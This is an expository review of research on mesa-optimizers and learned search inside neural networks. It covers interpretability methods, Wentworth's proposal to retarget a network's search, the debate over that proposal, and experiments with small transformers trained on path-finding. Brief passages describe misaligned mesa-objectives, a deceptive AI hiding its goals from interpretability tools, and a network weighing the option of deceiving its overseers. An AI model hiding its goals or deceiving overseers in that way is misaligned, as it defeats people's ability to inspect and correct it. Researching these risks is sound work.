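# Searching for learned search and planning inside trained neural networks

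## Background: the mesa-optimizer hypothesis and how it can be tested

A mesa-optimizer is a trained neural network that internally searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. The hypothesis is that training can produce this search without anyone programming it, because searching is sometimes a good way to do the task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term, and the idea has since been central to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In 2019, mesa-optimizers were a theoretical possibility with no known example. Since 2022, researchers have looked for them in networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write text.

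### What training does, and what good play leaves open

A neural network is a calculation done in a series of layers. The first layer takes in numbers describing an input, such as a chess position, and each layer multiplies and combines the numbers it receives. The final numbers represent the output, such as the probability of each legal move. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and it has a fixed number of steps, set by the layers. The multipliers are the network's weights. The intermediate results are its activations, which differ from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

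To train a neural network, the designer chooses a measure of success and a learning algorithm that sets the network's weights. The algorithm is usually some form of gradient descent, which calculates how small changes to the weights would alter the score, adjusts the weights slightly to improve it, and repeats this a very large number of times. The designer specifies how answers are scored but not how the network should reach them, so two settings of the weights that score equally well may carry out quite different procedures.

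One such procedure is a large collection of heuristics, rules that pick an action from features of the present situation without working out consequences. Another is search. The two can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a short list of rules plays perfectly, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, and so does a program that examines every continuation to the end of the game, so a flawless record would be consistent with either.

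Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) with rewards for picking the best tic-tac-toe move. The trained models found it 27 to 76% of the time, against at most 8% for untrained models answering in the same format. Internally, the models mostly represented facts already explicit in the prompt, such as whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, and represented strategic situations and board symmetries only weakly. Rotating or reflecting a board should rotate or reflect the chosen move, but this happened on only about 57% of boards. This failure is evidence against a deep grasp of the game, but it is much harder to show from behaviour that a model does have one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that an agent that plays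 the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban very well might be using complex learned heuristics rather than planning, and that only its internals could settle the question.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through a space of options (possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is their example of something that fails the definition. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so; its designer did the optimizing by looking through possible caps. Likewise, training reduces an ordinary image classifier's errors without making it an optimizer.

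The definition has three parts, and a network could meet some without the others. The network's own computation must range over a space of options, search that space so that the output depends on how the options compare, and contain an identifiable part, the objective, that scores them. A route-finder with "get to the exit" built into every step would have options and a search, but no identifiable objective.

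The objective is easy to find in a hand-written search algorithm. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) give two examples. In the route-finding algorithm A*, the objective is a target coordinate. In Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use to explore possible continuations, it is a function that evaluates positions. They acknowledge that nobody knows what form the objective would take in learned search, and they are also unsure what counts as search. People disagree over whether natural selection does, and a strong chess player often looks for threats that any good plan must answer, without listing whole plans. A network that worked this way might be searching without containing anything like a list of candidate moves.

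Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the "base optimizer" and the measure it improves the "base objective". If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, its own objective is the "mesa-objective". The prefix "mesa", meaning below, is a proposed opposite of "meta", meaning above. The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger defended defining optimizers by their structure, even though behaviour is much easier to observe. He argued that the point is to ask how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, which is hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like. The definition is difficult to apply, however. The 2019 paper says it would be hard to tell whether any given model qualifies, because interpretability was so limited and no general, precise definition of "optimizer"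 was available.

### Why alignment researchers care

Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that earns reward for reaching a door in a maze. In every training maze, the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which objective the agent learns. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door.

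A network that searches is more worrying than one that simply breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, because it can find new and effective routes to an objective its designers never intended. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) uses the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. It also describes a second danger, that a system might develop powerful optimization when its programmers wanted none.

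All this assumes that search gives a system enough structure for its objectives to be coherent, as the paper notes in a footnote. The paper leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. It is also unclear how far the worry applies to current systems. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unresolved whether modern AI agents, which certainly appear to reason, internally optimize a goal. It also distinguishes the agentic sense of "mesa-optimizer" from another use of the term, for networks that internally fit a regression to the examples in their input. This fitting is a kind of optimization, but it doesn't involve pursuing a goal through actions.

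### Planning, look-ahead and search

Researchers use these three words loosely and often interchangeably, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart. A chess puzzle from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, shows the difference. White is to play and has one winning move, knight to g6, which gives the knight away. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, and it is checkmate. (A "move" here is one player's turn, so the rook move is the third.)

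A network could find knight to g6 with a heuristic. If similar sacrifices near an enemy king often won in the training data, a rule based on that pattern would be enough to select the move, and the network would not need to compute the rook's later move.

A network plans when it internally represents future actions and uses them to choose its present one. For example, a chess network is planning if its activations encode "rook to h4" while it is still choosing its first move, and that encoding affects the choice. Planning along a line of play is called look-ahead. A network that considers only one line is still looking ahead if it chooses the first move because of where the line ends, such as a knight move that leads through a pawn move and a rook move to checkmate.

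To search, the network would have to generate at least one other candidate, perhaps a quieter knight move, evaluate what each leads to, and pick the better. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search in nearly these terms, as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They add that the plans may be incomplete and the evaluation rough. Bush and colleagues have similar criteria for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Part of the disagreement over what the Sokoban agent does is about which of these words to use and how to define them.

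Of the three, only search matches the middle part of the 2019 definition, and a network that searches is a mesa-optimizer only if it also represents the objective that ranks the candidates. Evidence for look-ahead is therefore weaker evidence for mesa-optimization than it may seem. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether their chess network compares lines of play. Cruz (2025) later examined that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

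### Policies, values and model-free training

Most of the networks in this research output a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and a value, which gives the expected result. In the puzzle above, a good policy would put most of its probability on knight to g6, and a good value would show White almost certainly winning. Sometimes the two outputs come from separate policy and value networks, and sometimes they come from two "heads" on one shared body, as in the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

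Chess engines of this type normally use the network inside a Monte Carlo tree search that programmers wrote. The engine tries out moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and repeats. This search happens outside the network and is not learned, so researchers interested in learned search remove it and study what the network does in a single forward pass.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Designers build planning into some agents, such as MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that applies tree search to a model of its environment. They give a model-free agent only observations and rewards, with no environment model or planning procedure, though its network may develop either during training. Model-free agents are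 therefore good test subjects, because any planning they do came from training.

### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a particular property, such as where a box will go next, from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations, label each case with the property, fit the classifier, and test it on new cases. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses the example of a probe that scores 87.8 to show that a score means little without a comparison. Even a network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input, and a flexible probe may memorize the answers or learn to compute them itself. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a randomized network, on the raw input, or on shuffled labels that it could only memorize, and measure how much higher the original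 probe scores.

A probe that beats these comparisons shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it. Nagar and Tan gave their tic-tac-toe models boards that could never arise in a real game. Probes separated these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models still produced ordinary moves. A probe may also detect the wrong property. NicholasKees and janus note that a probe for "king safety" in chess might be picking up the number of pieces on the board. If a linear probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form the probe misses.

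Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers replace some of the activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations, then run it on the Colosseum sentence with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching activations from an altered input into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while the reverse swap shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components could produce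 the behaviour alone, for example, corrupting one of them changes nothing, even though restoring one would be enough.

Patching results also depend on the pair of inputs. The two landmark sentences can locate the part that handles the landmark, but not the part that handles English, because both sentences are in English. A chess study of look-ahead therefore needs pairs of positions that differ in a detail that matters only a few moves later. Even with a good pair, a positive result shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Patching is still a stricter test than probing. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could decode an upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but that patching at that point redirected the rhyme in only one model.

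Ablation is the bluntest of the three methods. Researchers set a chosen activation, connection or attention weight (which controls how much information passes from one position in the input to another) to zero and measure what gets worse. If performance collapses, something depended on the missing part. But the part may never be zero in normal operation, so the damage could come mostly from the network being in an unusual state rather than from lost information. Some researchers substitute the part's average value instead, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that this is open to the same objection. Redundancy can also hide a real effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual one, and in one study these made up for about 70% of the loss. It is useful to compare the result with ablations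 of other parts on the same scale, because if those do little harm, general damage is a poor explanation.

The methods are most convincing together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls evidence strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on examples not used to form the hypothesis. Such evidence would show that a mechanism exists and has effects, but the mechanism might still not determine the output in every case. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess positions where look-ahead may run normally but be overridden.

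The objective is the hardest part of the definition to test with these tools. If editing a represented future move changes what the network does, that is good evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show what objective, if any, the network used to score the plan. To find out, researchers would have to find whatever does the scoring, replace it with a different goal, and see whether the network then pursued the new goal as capably as the old one. Some alignment researchers hope to replace a network's goal in this way as a safety measure, which they call retargeting the search.

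## Arguments from theory: why a network might contain search, and what finding it would allow

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed retargeting, which means using interpretability tools to set an AI's goal directly. He complained that people who hoped to use existing training methods to align AI tended to describe a complicated scheme and then add that good interpretability tools would make it work better. He argued that if the tools were good enough to set the goal directly, nobody would need the scheme.

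This works only if two assumptions hold. First, the AI has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intentions, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). Second, training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the network, meaning one that takes its goal as an input and works for many goals. Wentworth borrows the second assumption from the 2019 argument for mesa-optimization. If both hold, researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

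The edit is trivial in a hand-written program. If someone overwrites the target coordinate in the route-finding algorithm A*, it finds routes to the new target just as well. Wentworth bets that a capable network will have a similar slot for its goal, even though nobody designed one.

Retargeting is attractive because it would bypass inner misalignment. Training affects a network's objective only indirectly, by rewarding behavior, so the agent trained in mazes with red doors may learn to seek either doors or red things. Whichever it learned, researchers can set doors as the goal directly, as long as the agent has a concept of a door and a search that can take that concept as its goal.

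Researchers would still have to choose the right goal, which is the problem of outer alignment. Wentworth therefore didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. He also thought researchers would probably have to build the target from the AI's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and might need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned AI from developing. If either assumption failed, he argued, many rival schemes would probably be in trouble too. He added that an AI with no retargetable search might not be very dangerous, but this holds only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which he offered as a possibility.

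Wentworth publishes a research plan around the end of most years, and both *The Plan* (2023) and *The Plan* (2025) still lead up to retargeting. By his own account, the method is not yet usable because it first requires understanding agency and abstraction well enough to build reliable interpretability tools.

### What kind of search

Wentworth argued in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that efficient search rarely works by generating complete plans, discarding the bad ones, and repeating. He was responding to the many readers of the proposal who had pictured this method, which he calls "babble and prune", and doubted that training would produce it because it is far too slow for most real problems.

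His example is a trip to the grocery store. A busy person notices that free time is scarce and stores are plentiful, so they choose a time first and then a store near where they'll be. If they want frozen food, they choose a time when they'll be going straight home. Each step rules out an enormous number of plans at once, so they don't have to imagine dozens of complete trips and rank them. A* similarly avoids listing whole routes. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it works out how to reach places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which of them to pursue.

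Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its input and output. It takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to handle every possible problem. On this view, an observer checks that the search is working by evaluating a plan's consequences, but the search itself may or may not evaluate them.

One difficulty is that efficient search relies on heuristics, which tend to be specialized. (A heuristic here is a rule of thumb for deciding where to search, not a rule that picks the action on its own.) Wentworth has two answers. One is that a system can make its own heuristics by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line to the exit. The length of that line is still a useful guide to which direction to explore in the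 real maze. The same method works on many problems, so a system that had learned it could produce heuristics for goals it had never encountered.

His other answer is that heuristics often depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with a full calendar, looking for a free slot first is a good approach whether they are planning a meeting, a vacation or a workout. Straight-line distance is a good guide for most road trips, whatever the destination. A system could learn heuristics like these and keep using them after its goal changed.

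Commenters on the post disagreed about whether to call all this search. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that the definition seems to cover fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix, which computes the answer directly without weighing any alternatives. Alex Turner suggested the name "general-purpose planning", but Wentworth wanted to evoke algorithms like A*. Leon Lang asked whether solving the smaller problems would still require guessing. Wentworth replied that guessing fails when there are many things to decide at once, but is fine for the small problems that remain after a search has broken up a big one.

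A network might meet Wentworth's definition by accepting many goals and returning good plans, while hardly ever comparing one candidate with another. An experiment designed to find such comparisons could therefore find none in a network that he would regard as a clear example of general-purpose search.

### Objections to retargeting

Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, thought retargeting was an interesting baseline but doubted that the AI systems that matter will contain a retargetable search. He considers this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by fairly weak arguments. He also argued that a model limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It could compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work would go into generating those plans, so changing the goal used to choose among them might not make much difference.

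Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be assuming brute-force search, and brought up A*. Shah answered that A* would be harder to retarget, because researchers would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal. Wentworth's points about mazes and distances were a response to this objection.

They made more progress once Shah distinguished two designs. In one, the whole AI is a single search with one fixed goal. Training would then strongly favor shortcuts for that goal, with no obvious pressure to keep the search general. In the other, the AI repeatedly calls a search subroutine with different goals, which another part of the system chooses. Wentworth had the second design in mind. Shah then asked what the mesa-objective would be in that case, and what exactly researchers would retarget.

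Wentworth answered that researchers would replace the goal of the outermost call and let the search set its own subgoals. For example, a search that is planning a vacation might call itself to plan the journey to the airport, and then again to find a taxi. Shah accepted that a learned program could have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part.

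The two also disagreed about whether an adult human's search could easily be retargeted. Shah doubted it, even for someone able to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, because people already take on fairly arbitrary jobs. His example, repeated in the follow-up post, is Benito, who helps run the web forum LessWrong. Within a couple of years, Benito had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and set the forum's moderation policies. But Wentworth conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits, and that a person with one hardwired goal would be quite unlike a normal human.

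Mark Xu, in a comment collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, illustrated the problem of specialized heuristics with the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish has a search, which is easy to give a new goal, and heuristics that speed up the search by judging which moves are likely to win. If someone wanted it to maximize its number of pawns instead, the search would still run, but its judgments about winning would help little and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process. Xu argued that the same would hold for human values, since an AI could have the concept of human values and still be bad at estimating how its actions would affect them in the long run.

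Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the AI systems people worry about are the ones that generalize well, so whatever they do must work across many tasks and environments. Xu answered that general abilities can still be very uneven. Humans could in theory devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are far better at pursuing status. An AI retargeted toward human values might likewise be worse at its new goal than its rivals are at theirs, and lose out to them. Kokotajlo didn't expect competition to be that intense, and thought an AI pursuing human values inefficiently might still do well enough. Xu thought even moderate competition would matter, because he expected the gap in efficiency to be vast.

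Wentworth's maze example doesn't fully answer this. Straight-line distance helps in reaching any point in a maze, but knowing which moves win at chess doesn't help much with hoarding pawns. How much of a network's skill would survive a change of goal is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between a network that has only had one goal and one that has had to handle thousands.

Evan R. Murphy agreed that Xu had a good argument against retargeting the search, but not against looking for it. If researchers could tell which goal a model was pursuing, they could retrain it, adjusting the process until it learned the goal they wanted. They might not have to repeat all of the training, since the search could form and its goal could stabilize well before the end.

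The assumption about concepts is also disputable. It rests on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) divides into three claims: that short summaries capture most of what matters about distant parts of the world, that many different kinds of mind will arrive at the same summaries, and that human minds are among them. The hypothesis seems more plausible for the concept of a tree than for the concept of justice. One commenter on Wentworth's plan objected that many concepts related to human values wouldn't be natural for an AI.

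If an AI lacked the concept that researchers wanted, they would have to build it out of concepts the AI did have. In the 2023 post's example, the goal is a modest one, to keep at least one human alive, but the AI has no concept of a human. Researchers might try "featherless biped", as Plato supposedly did, but that description also fits a plucked chicken, so they would have to exclude chickens. The further the AI's concepts were from human ones, the longer the description would become, and any exception the researchers forgot would be a loophole. Wentworth recognized some of this. He guessed that the AI's internal language would express "what the user intends" more easily than "human values", and said researchers would need experiments to find out which targets were feasible.

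Shah's other main objection was that retargeting gains nothing from partial interpretability. He compared it with debate, a proposal in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. A debater that can show only that certain neurons in its opponent are active can still use this to warn the judge that the opponent is thinking about making pathogens, whereas retargeting requires researchers to find both the search process and the concept and connect them correctly. Wentworth agreed that the choice between the methods depends partly on this point. Murphy's suggestion weakens the objection slightly, since it requires researchers to read the goal but not to edit it.

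Another commenter worried that a deceptive AI would hide its goals from the tools. A possible but very expensive answer is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, to catch a bad goal before the AI can disguise it.

### Short programs and expensive ones

All of this assumes that training would produce a search process. The main argument that it would, which goes back to Hubinger and colleagues, is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and instructions for finding good answers can be much shorter than a list of them. NicholasKees and janus compare a book of chess openings with a program that looks through the consequences of each move. The program could in principle arrive at the same moves and would be much shorter.

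Wentworth argues that training might favor short programs because a procedure that needs only some of a network's weights leaves the others free to take almost any value. Many different settings of the weights then carry out the same procedure, so training is more likely to find one of them. He also argues that a network could develop a retargetable search, one that can take any goal, even if it was trained on only one task. A search that divides its problem into smaller ones has a different goal for each, and one reusable search process is more compact than a separate process for each subgoal.

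Thane Ruthenis suggested a further reason in the comments, which Wentworth accepted as a good point he had missed. Agents in the real world often meet new situations, for which they can't have memorized a response. If failure is fatal, there is direct pressure to be able to solve new problems.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objected that the simplicity argument ignores how much computation a program uses. His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow for all but very short lists. Human programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. But a neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory, which Vendrov illustrates as at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions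 per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training looks for the weights that perform best within those limits, and any computation the network uses for search can't be used for better heuristics.

Vendrov also doubts that training favors short programs, and thinks it favors small weights instead. He argued that if a large language model such as GPT-3 were a short program, it should compress to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, people managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that short programs and small weights may be more closely related than they seem. He described unpublished mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer independent features occupy larger regions of good weights.

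Vendrov's original conclusion allowed for exceptions. He thought search might well emerge in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes, because a network would have no good shortcuts to learn instead. He was also unsure about AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games. He doubted that its policy network searches when it runs alone, but that network learns to imitate the results of a search, so it might fail in similar ways to a search.

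Vendrov said Wentworth's follow-up post had moved him substantially toward expecting algorithms like A* inside networks. He considered the existence of general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for such algorithms, despite the computation they require. He still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought the argument from reusable search was good, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly on their own results.

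### Where the narrowing happens

In "Searching for Search" (November 2022), NicholasKees and janus describe search as narrowing a large set of possible solutions to one, which doesn't require listing the candidates. Going from 2^N possibilities to one takes N bits of optimization, because each bit halves the number left. Some of those bits come from comparing finished candidates, but other steps in the process may supply many more.

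One such step is to describe the problem in better concepts. Strong chess players remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. This suggests that their concepts don't cover most of the possible arrangements, which rarely come up in play. Some concepts also apply anywhere on the board, such as a pin, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Such concepts leave a smaller space to search, and good options make up a larger share of it, so they are easier to find.

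Another approach is to search among constraints instead of solutions, as chess players do when they look for threats. Almost any long trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, so a traveler can settle those parts before choosing the destination. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to rely on constraints like these because they are useful for many goals.

A search's internal structure depends on which of these methods it uses. Its candidates might be threats or solutions to an easier version of the problem, and they need not correspond to any move the network could make. Heavily compressed concepts are also harder to recognize, because compression removes the regularities that would distinguish them from noise.

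### What fits into one forward pass

A chess example shows how tight the limits are. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 possible lines of play three plies deep (a ply is one player's turn). Suppose the network searching them is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers. If it examined one line per layer, it would cover 15 of the 27,000, or about 0.06%. To cover them all, it would have to examine 1,800 per layer.

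A layer does many computations in parallel, so it could examine more than one line. Steps that have to happen in order are more tightly limited. As NicholasKees and janus explain, information in a transformer passes only from each layer to the next, so a single forward pass can't contain a longer chain of steps than its layers allow. A search that must finish one line before choosing the next will soon run out of layers.

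The layers of a standard transformer also don't share weights. If a search had to evaluate positions in the sixth layer and again in the eleventh, training would have to produce two separate evaluators. This weakens the argument from simplicity. A search program is short mainly because it reuses the same routines, and much of that saving is lost if the network needs a new copy for each use. Transformers do apply the same weights to every position in their input, so a chess network that receives each square as a separate input can run one routine on all 64 squares at once. This lets the network do more at each step but doesn't increase the number of steps it can take.

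If good heuristics narrow the choice to three promising moves at each ply, the network has 27 lines to compare instead of 27,000. Picking one line out of 27,000 takes just under 15 bits, and the heuristics supply about ten of them before any comparison begins. Shah made much the same point, that most of the work lies in deciding what to consider.

Following a single line of play is easier still. It might need only three sequential steps, one per ply, which fit easily within 15 layers. The architecture makes brute-force search impractical and a small search awkward, but it doesn't greatly hinder look-ahead.

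There is also some evidence that transformers often form a rough answer in early layers and refine it in later ones. NicholasKees and janus suggest that this would suit an algorithm that alternates between solutions and constraints, using a first guess to find a flaw in it and then using that flaw to find a better guess. They also acknowledge that a transformer might contain only a large bag of heuristics.

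Recurrent networks are less restricted. They can reuse the same weights and feed their results back in, which makes them a more promising place to find a learned search. The Sokoban agent that Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues studied is recurrent. Language models can get around the limit by writing down their reasoning and reading it back on the next forward pass, which gives them as many steps as they have room to write. Part of this kind of search is visible in the text, and a user can often change its goal by changing the prompt. Shah later remarked that if AI remained this easy to redirect all the way to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment hadn't been a problem after all. Retargeting is meant for goals that can't be changed by prompting.

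### Looking for something with no known shape

If a network contains a general-purpose search, NicholasKees and janus expect it to be modular, with the goal in one part and the machinery that pursues it in another. They compare this with programming, where beginners learn to split code into functions that interact through a few inputs and outputs, so that changing one doesn't break the rest. Gradient descent might favor modularity for a similar reason. When every part of a network depends on every other, most changes to the weights do damage, and it is hard to improve one part without making another worse. Researchers could therefore start by looking for a process that works the same way for any goal, and for the part of the network that supplies the goal.

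An experiment can easily test something narrower than the question behind it. A linear probe for candidate moves, for example, would find nothing if the network stored them in a form the probe can't detect, or if it searched over threats instead. Editing the network's internals raises a related problem, because it isn't clear what it would mean to make a chess network treat its king as safe while leaving everything else it represents about the position unchanged.

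NicholasKees and janus suggest two approaches. One is to train transformers on tasks that seem to call for search, such as mazes and chess, where researchers can more easily predict what a search would look like. The other is to develop tools that measure many things at once. When researchers don't yet know which questions to ask, they may learn more from a rich set of observations than from a yes-or-no experiment.

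Rubi Hudson argued more pessimistically in 2024 that searching for search is so conceptually fraught that it may not be worth pursuing. One problem is that search is hard to distinguish from rule-following. A thermostat is the usual example of a system that follows a rule without searching, but one could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". A real search, meanwhile, may consider only some of the options and judge them by rules of thumb. The distinction is even less clear inside a network, because a search of unbounded length won't fit into a fixed number of layers, so the network has to approximate it with a series of heuristics. On this view, whether a network uses search or heuristics is partly a question about how the heuristics fit together.

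Searches also have little in common. They can range over actions, over outcomes from which the system works backward, or over points in between, such as the narrow passages of a maze. Binary search starts with all the options and repeatedly discards half of those left, while gradient descent starts with one option and keeps adjusting it. Hudson lists ten operations that a search might combine, including generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing and merging options. Some of these are interchangeable. For example, merging two options has the same result as changing one and deleting the other. Even someone who could watch a network do this might therefore not know how to describe the algorithm or predict what it would do in a new situation.

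Hudson tried to write a definition that covered all of these cases, but judged it too broad to help find search in a network. A narrow definition is usable, and looking for one particular algorithm may be worth trying, but it will miss any network whose method doesn't resemble an algorithm people would think of. Finding search might also be of little use. The main reason to look for it is to discover the network's goal, and perhaps replace it, but Hudson thinks many possible forms of search involve no consistent goal.

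This is a stronger argument against a general search detector than against studying one network on one game, where researchers know the rules and can define a plan or a candidate move fairly precisely. Hudson also recommends a narrower target, suggesting that researchers look for pieces of a search, such as the options under consideration or a single operation like evaluation. These are easier to define, and finding one would give researchers a place to start looking for the others. Some pieces would matter on their own. If a network represented the option of deceiving its overseers, that would be a warning even if nobody understood the process evaluating it.

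## Controlled experiments: small transformers trained on search problems

Several groups of researchers have studied learned search directly by choosing tasks that call for it. They generate random trees, graphs or mazes, train a small transformer to find paths through them, and work out how it finds them. If it searches, then the architecture can carry out a search within its fixed number of layers, and gradient descent can find the weights for it. Such a result doesn't show that ordinary training, on text or on a game full of useful patterns, would also produce search, because the researchers chose the problem, and often the examples, so that shortcuts would fail.

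### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to find paths in 16-node trees. The prompt lists the tree's connections, or edges, each as a parent followed by its child. It then gives the goal, which is always a leaf (a node with no children), and the root. The network has to write the path from root to goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. By the paper's formula, there are about 2 × 10^20 possible trees, too many for the network to have memorized the answers.

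The hard part is choosing a branch at a fork. Nothing about a node indicates which of its branches contains the goal, so the network has to trace several connections before it can output the next node. The network learned to trace backward from the goal, which is much easier because every node has only one parent.

Suppose the root, A, has two children, B and C. B leads to D, and D to the goal, G. C leads to E, and E to F. The network must name the node that comes after A on the path to G.

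- Layer 1 copies each parent to its child's position in the prompt, so the activations at D now record that its parent is B. It also copies the goal, G, to the last position, where the answer will appear.
- Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in G and adds its parent, D, at the last position.
- Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in D and adds B.
- Layer 4 finds the edge that ends in B and adds A. The path currently stands at A, so the next node is B.

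Here, the last two layers have no edges left to climb. The first layer only prepares the edges, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges this way, which is five for this six-layer network.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, replacing its output with its output from a different tree should not hurt performance, as long as the same node is two edges above the goal in both trees. Such replacements preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. Probe results also supported the account. A probe at the child's position scored only 0.11 out of 1 at identifying the edge before layer 1, but 1.00 after it.

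The network can also handle longer paths by climbing from several nodes at once. Some positions in the prompt, such as commas, hold nothing the task requires, and the network uses these "register tokens" as working memory. In one of the paper's examples, a nine-edge path runs through nodes 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10 and 11. Suppose one register starts climbing from node 6 and another from node 13. By the end of layer 4, the last position has climbed from 11 to 6, the first register from 6 to 13, and the second from 13 to 9. The last two layers can then join the three pieces where they overlap. When the researchers replaced the registers' activations with those from another tree, predictions hardly changed for goals up to five edges away, but changed significantly for more distant ones.

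The model also uses a fallback heuristic. Its last two layers raise the probability of any child of the current node that isn't a leaf. Such a child is often a good guess when the goal is still far away.

The climbing is a clear case of look-ahead, since the network computes later nodes on the path and uses them to choose the next one. It is a weaker case of search, because climbing from the goal never involves a choice between alternatives. The registers work on several pieces of path at once, but where each one starts depends mostly on its position in the prompt, not on how promising the node is. The network also takes its goal as an input, as Wentworth's retargeting requires, but only because the goal is written in the prompt.

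Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, and they say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms. Later theoretical work makes it less surprising that their model learned the task. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees, including trees that weren't in its training data, if it can write out its intermediate steps.

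### Searching a whole graph at once

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs. Several edges can lead to the same node in these graphs, so working backward from the goal can still require choosing between edges. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and must predict the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

The measure of difficulty was "lookahead", the number of steps a network has to search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. This is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because the network can find the right branch by ruling out the others.

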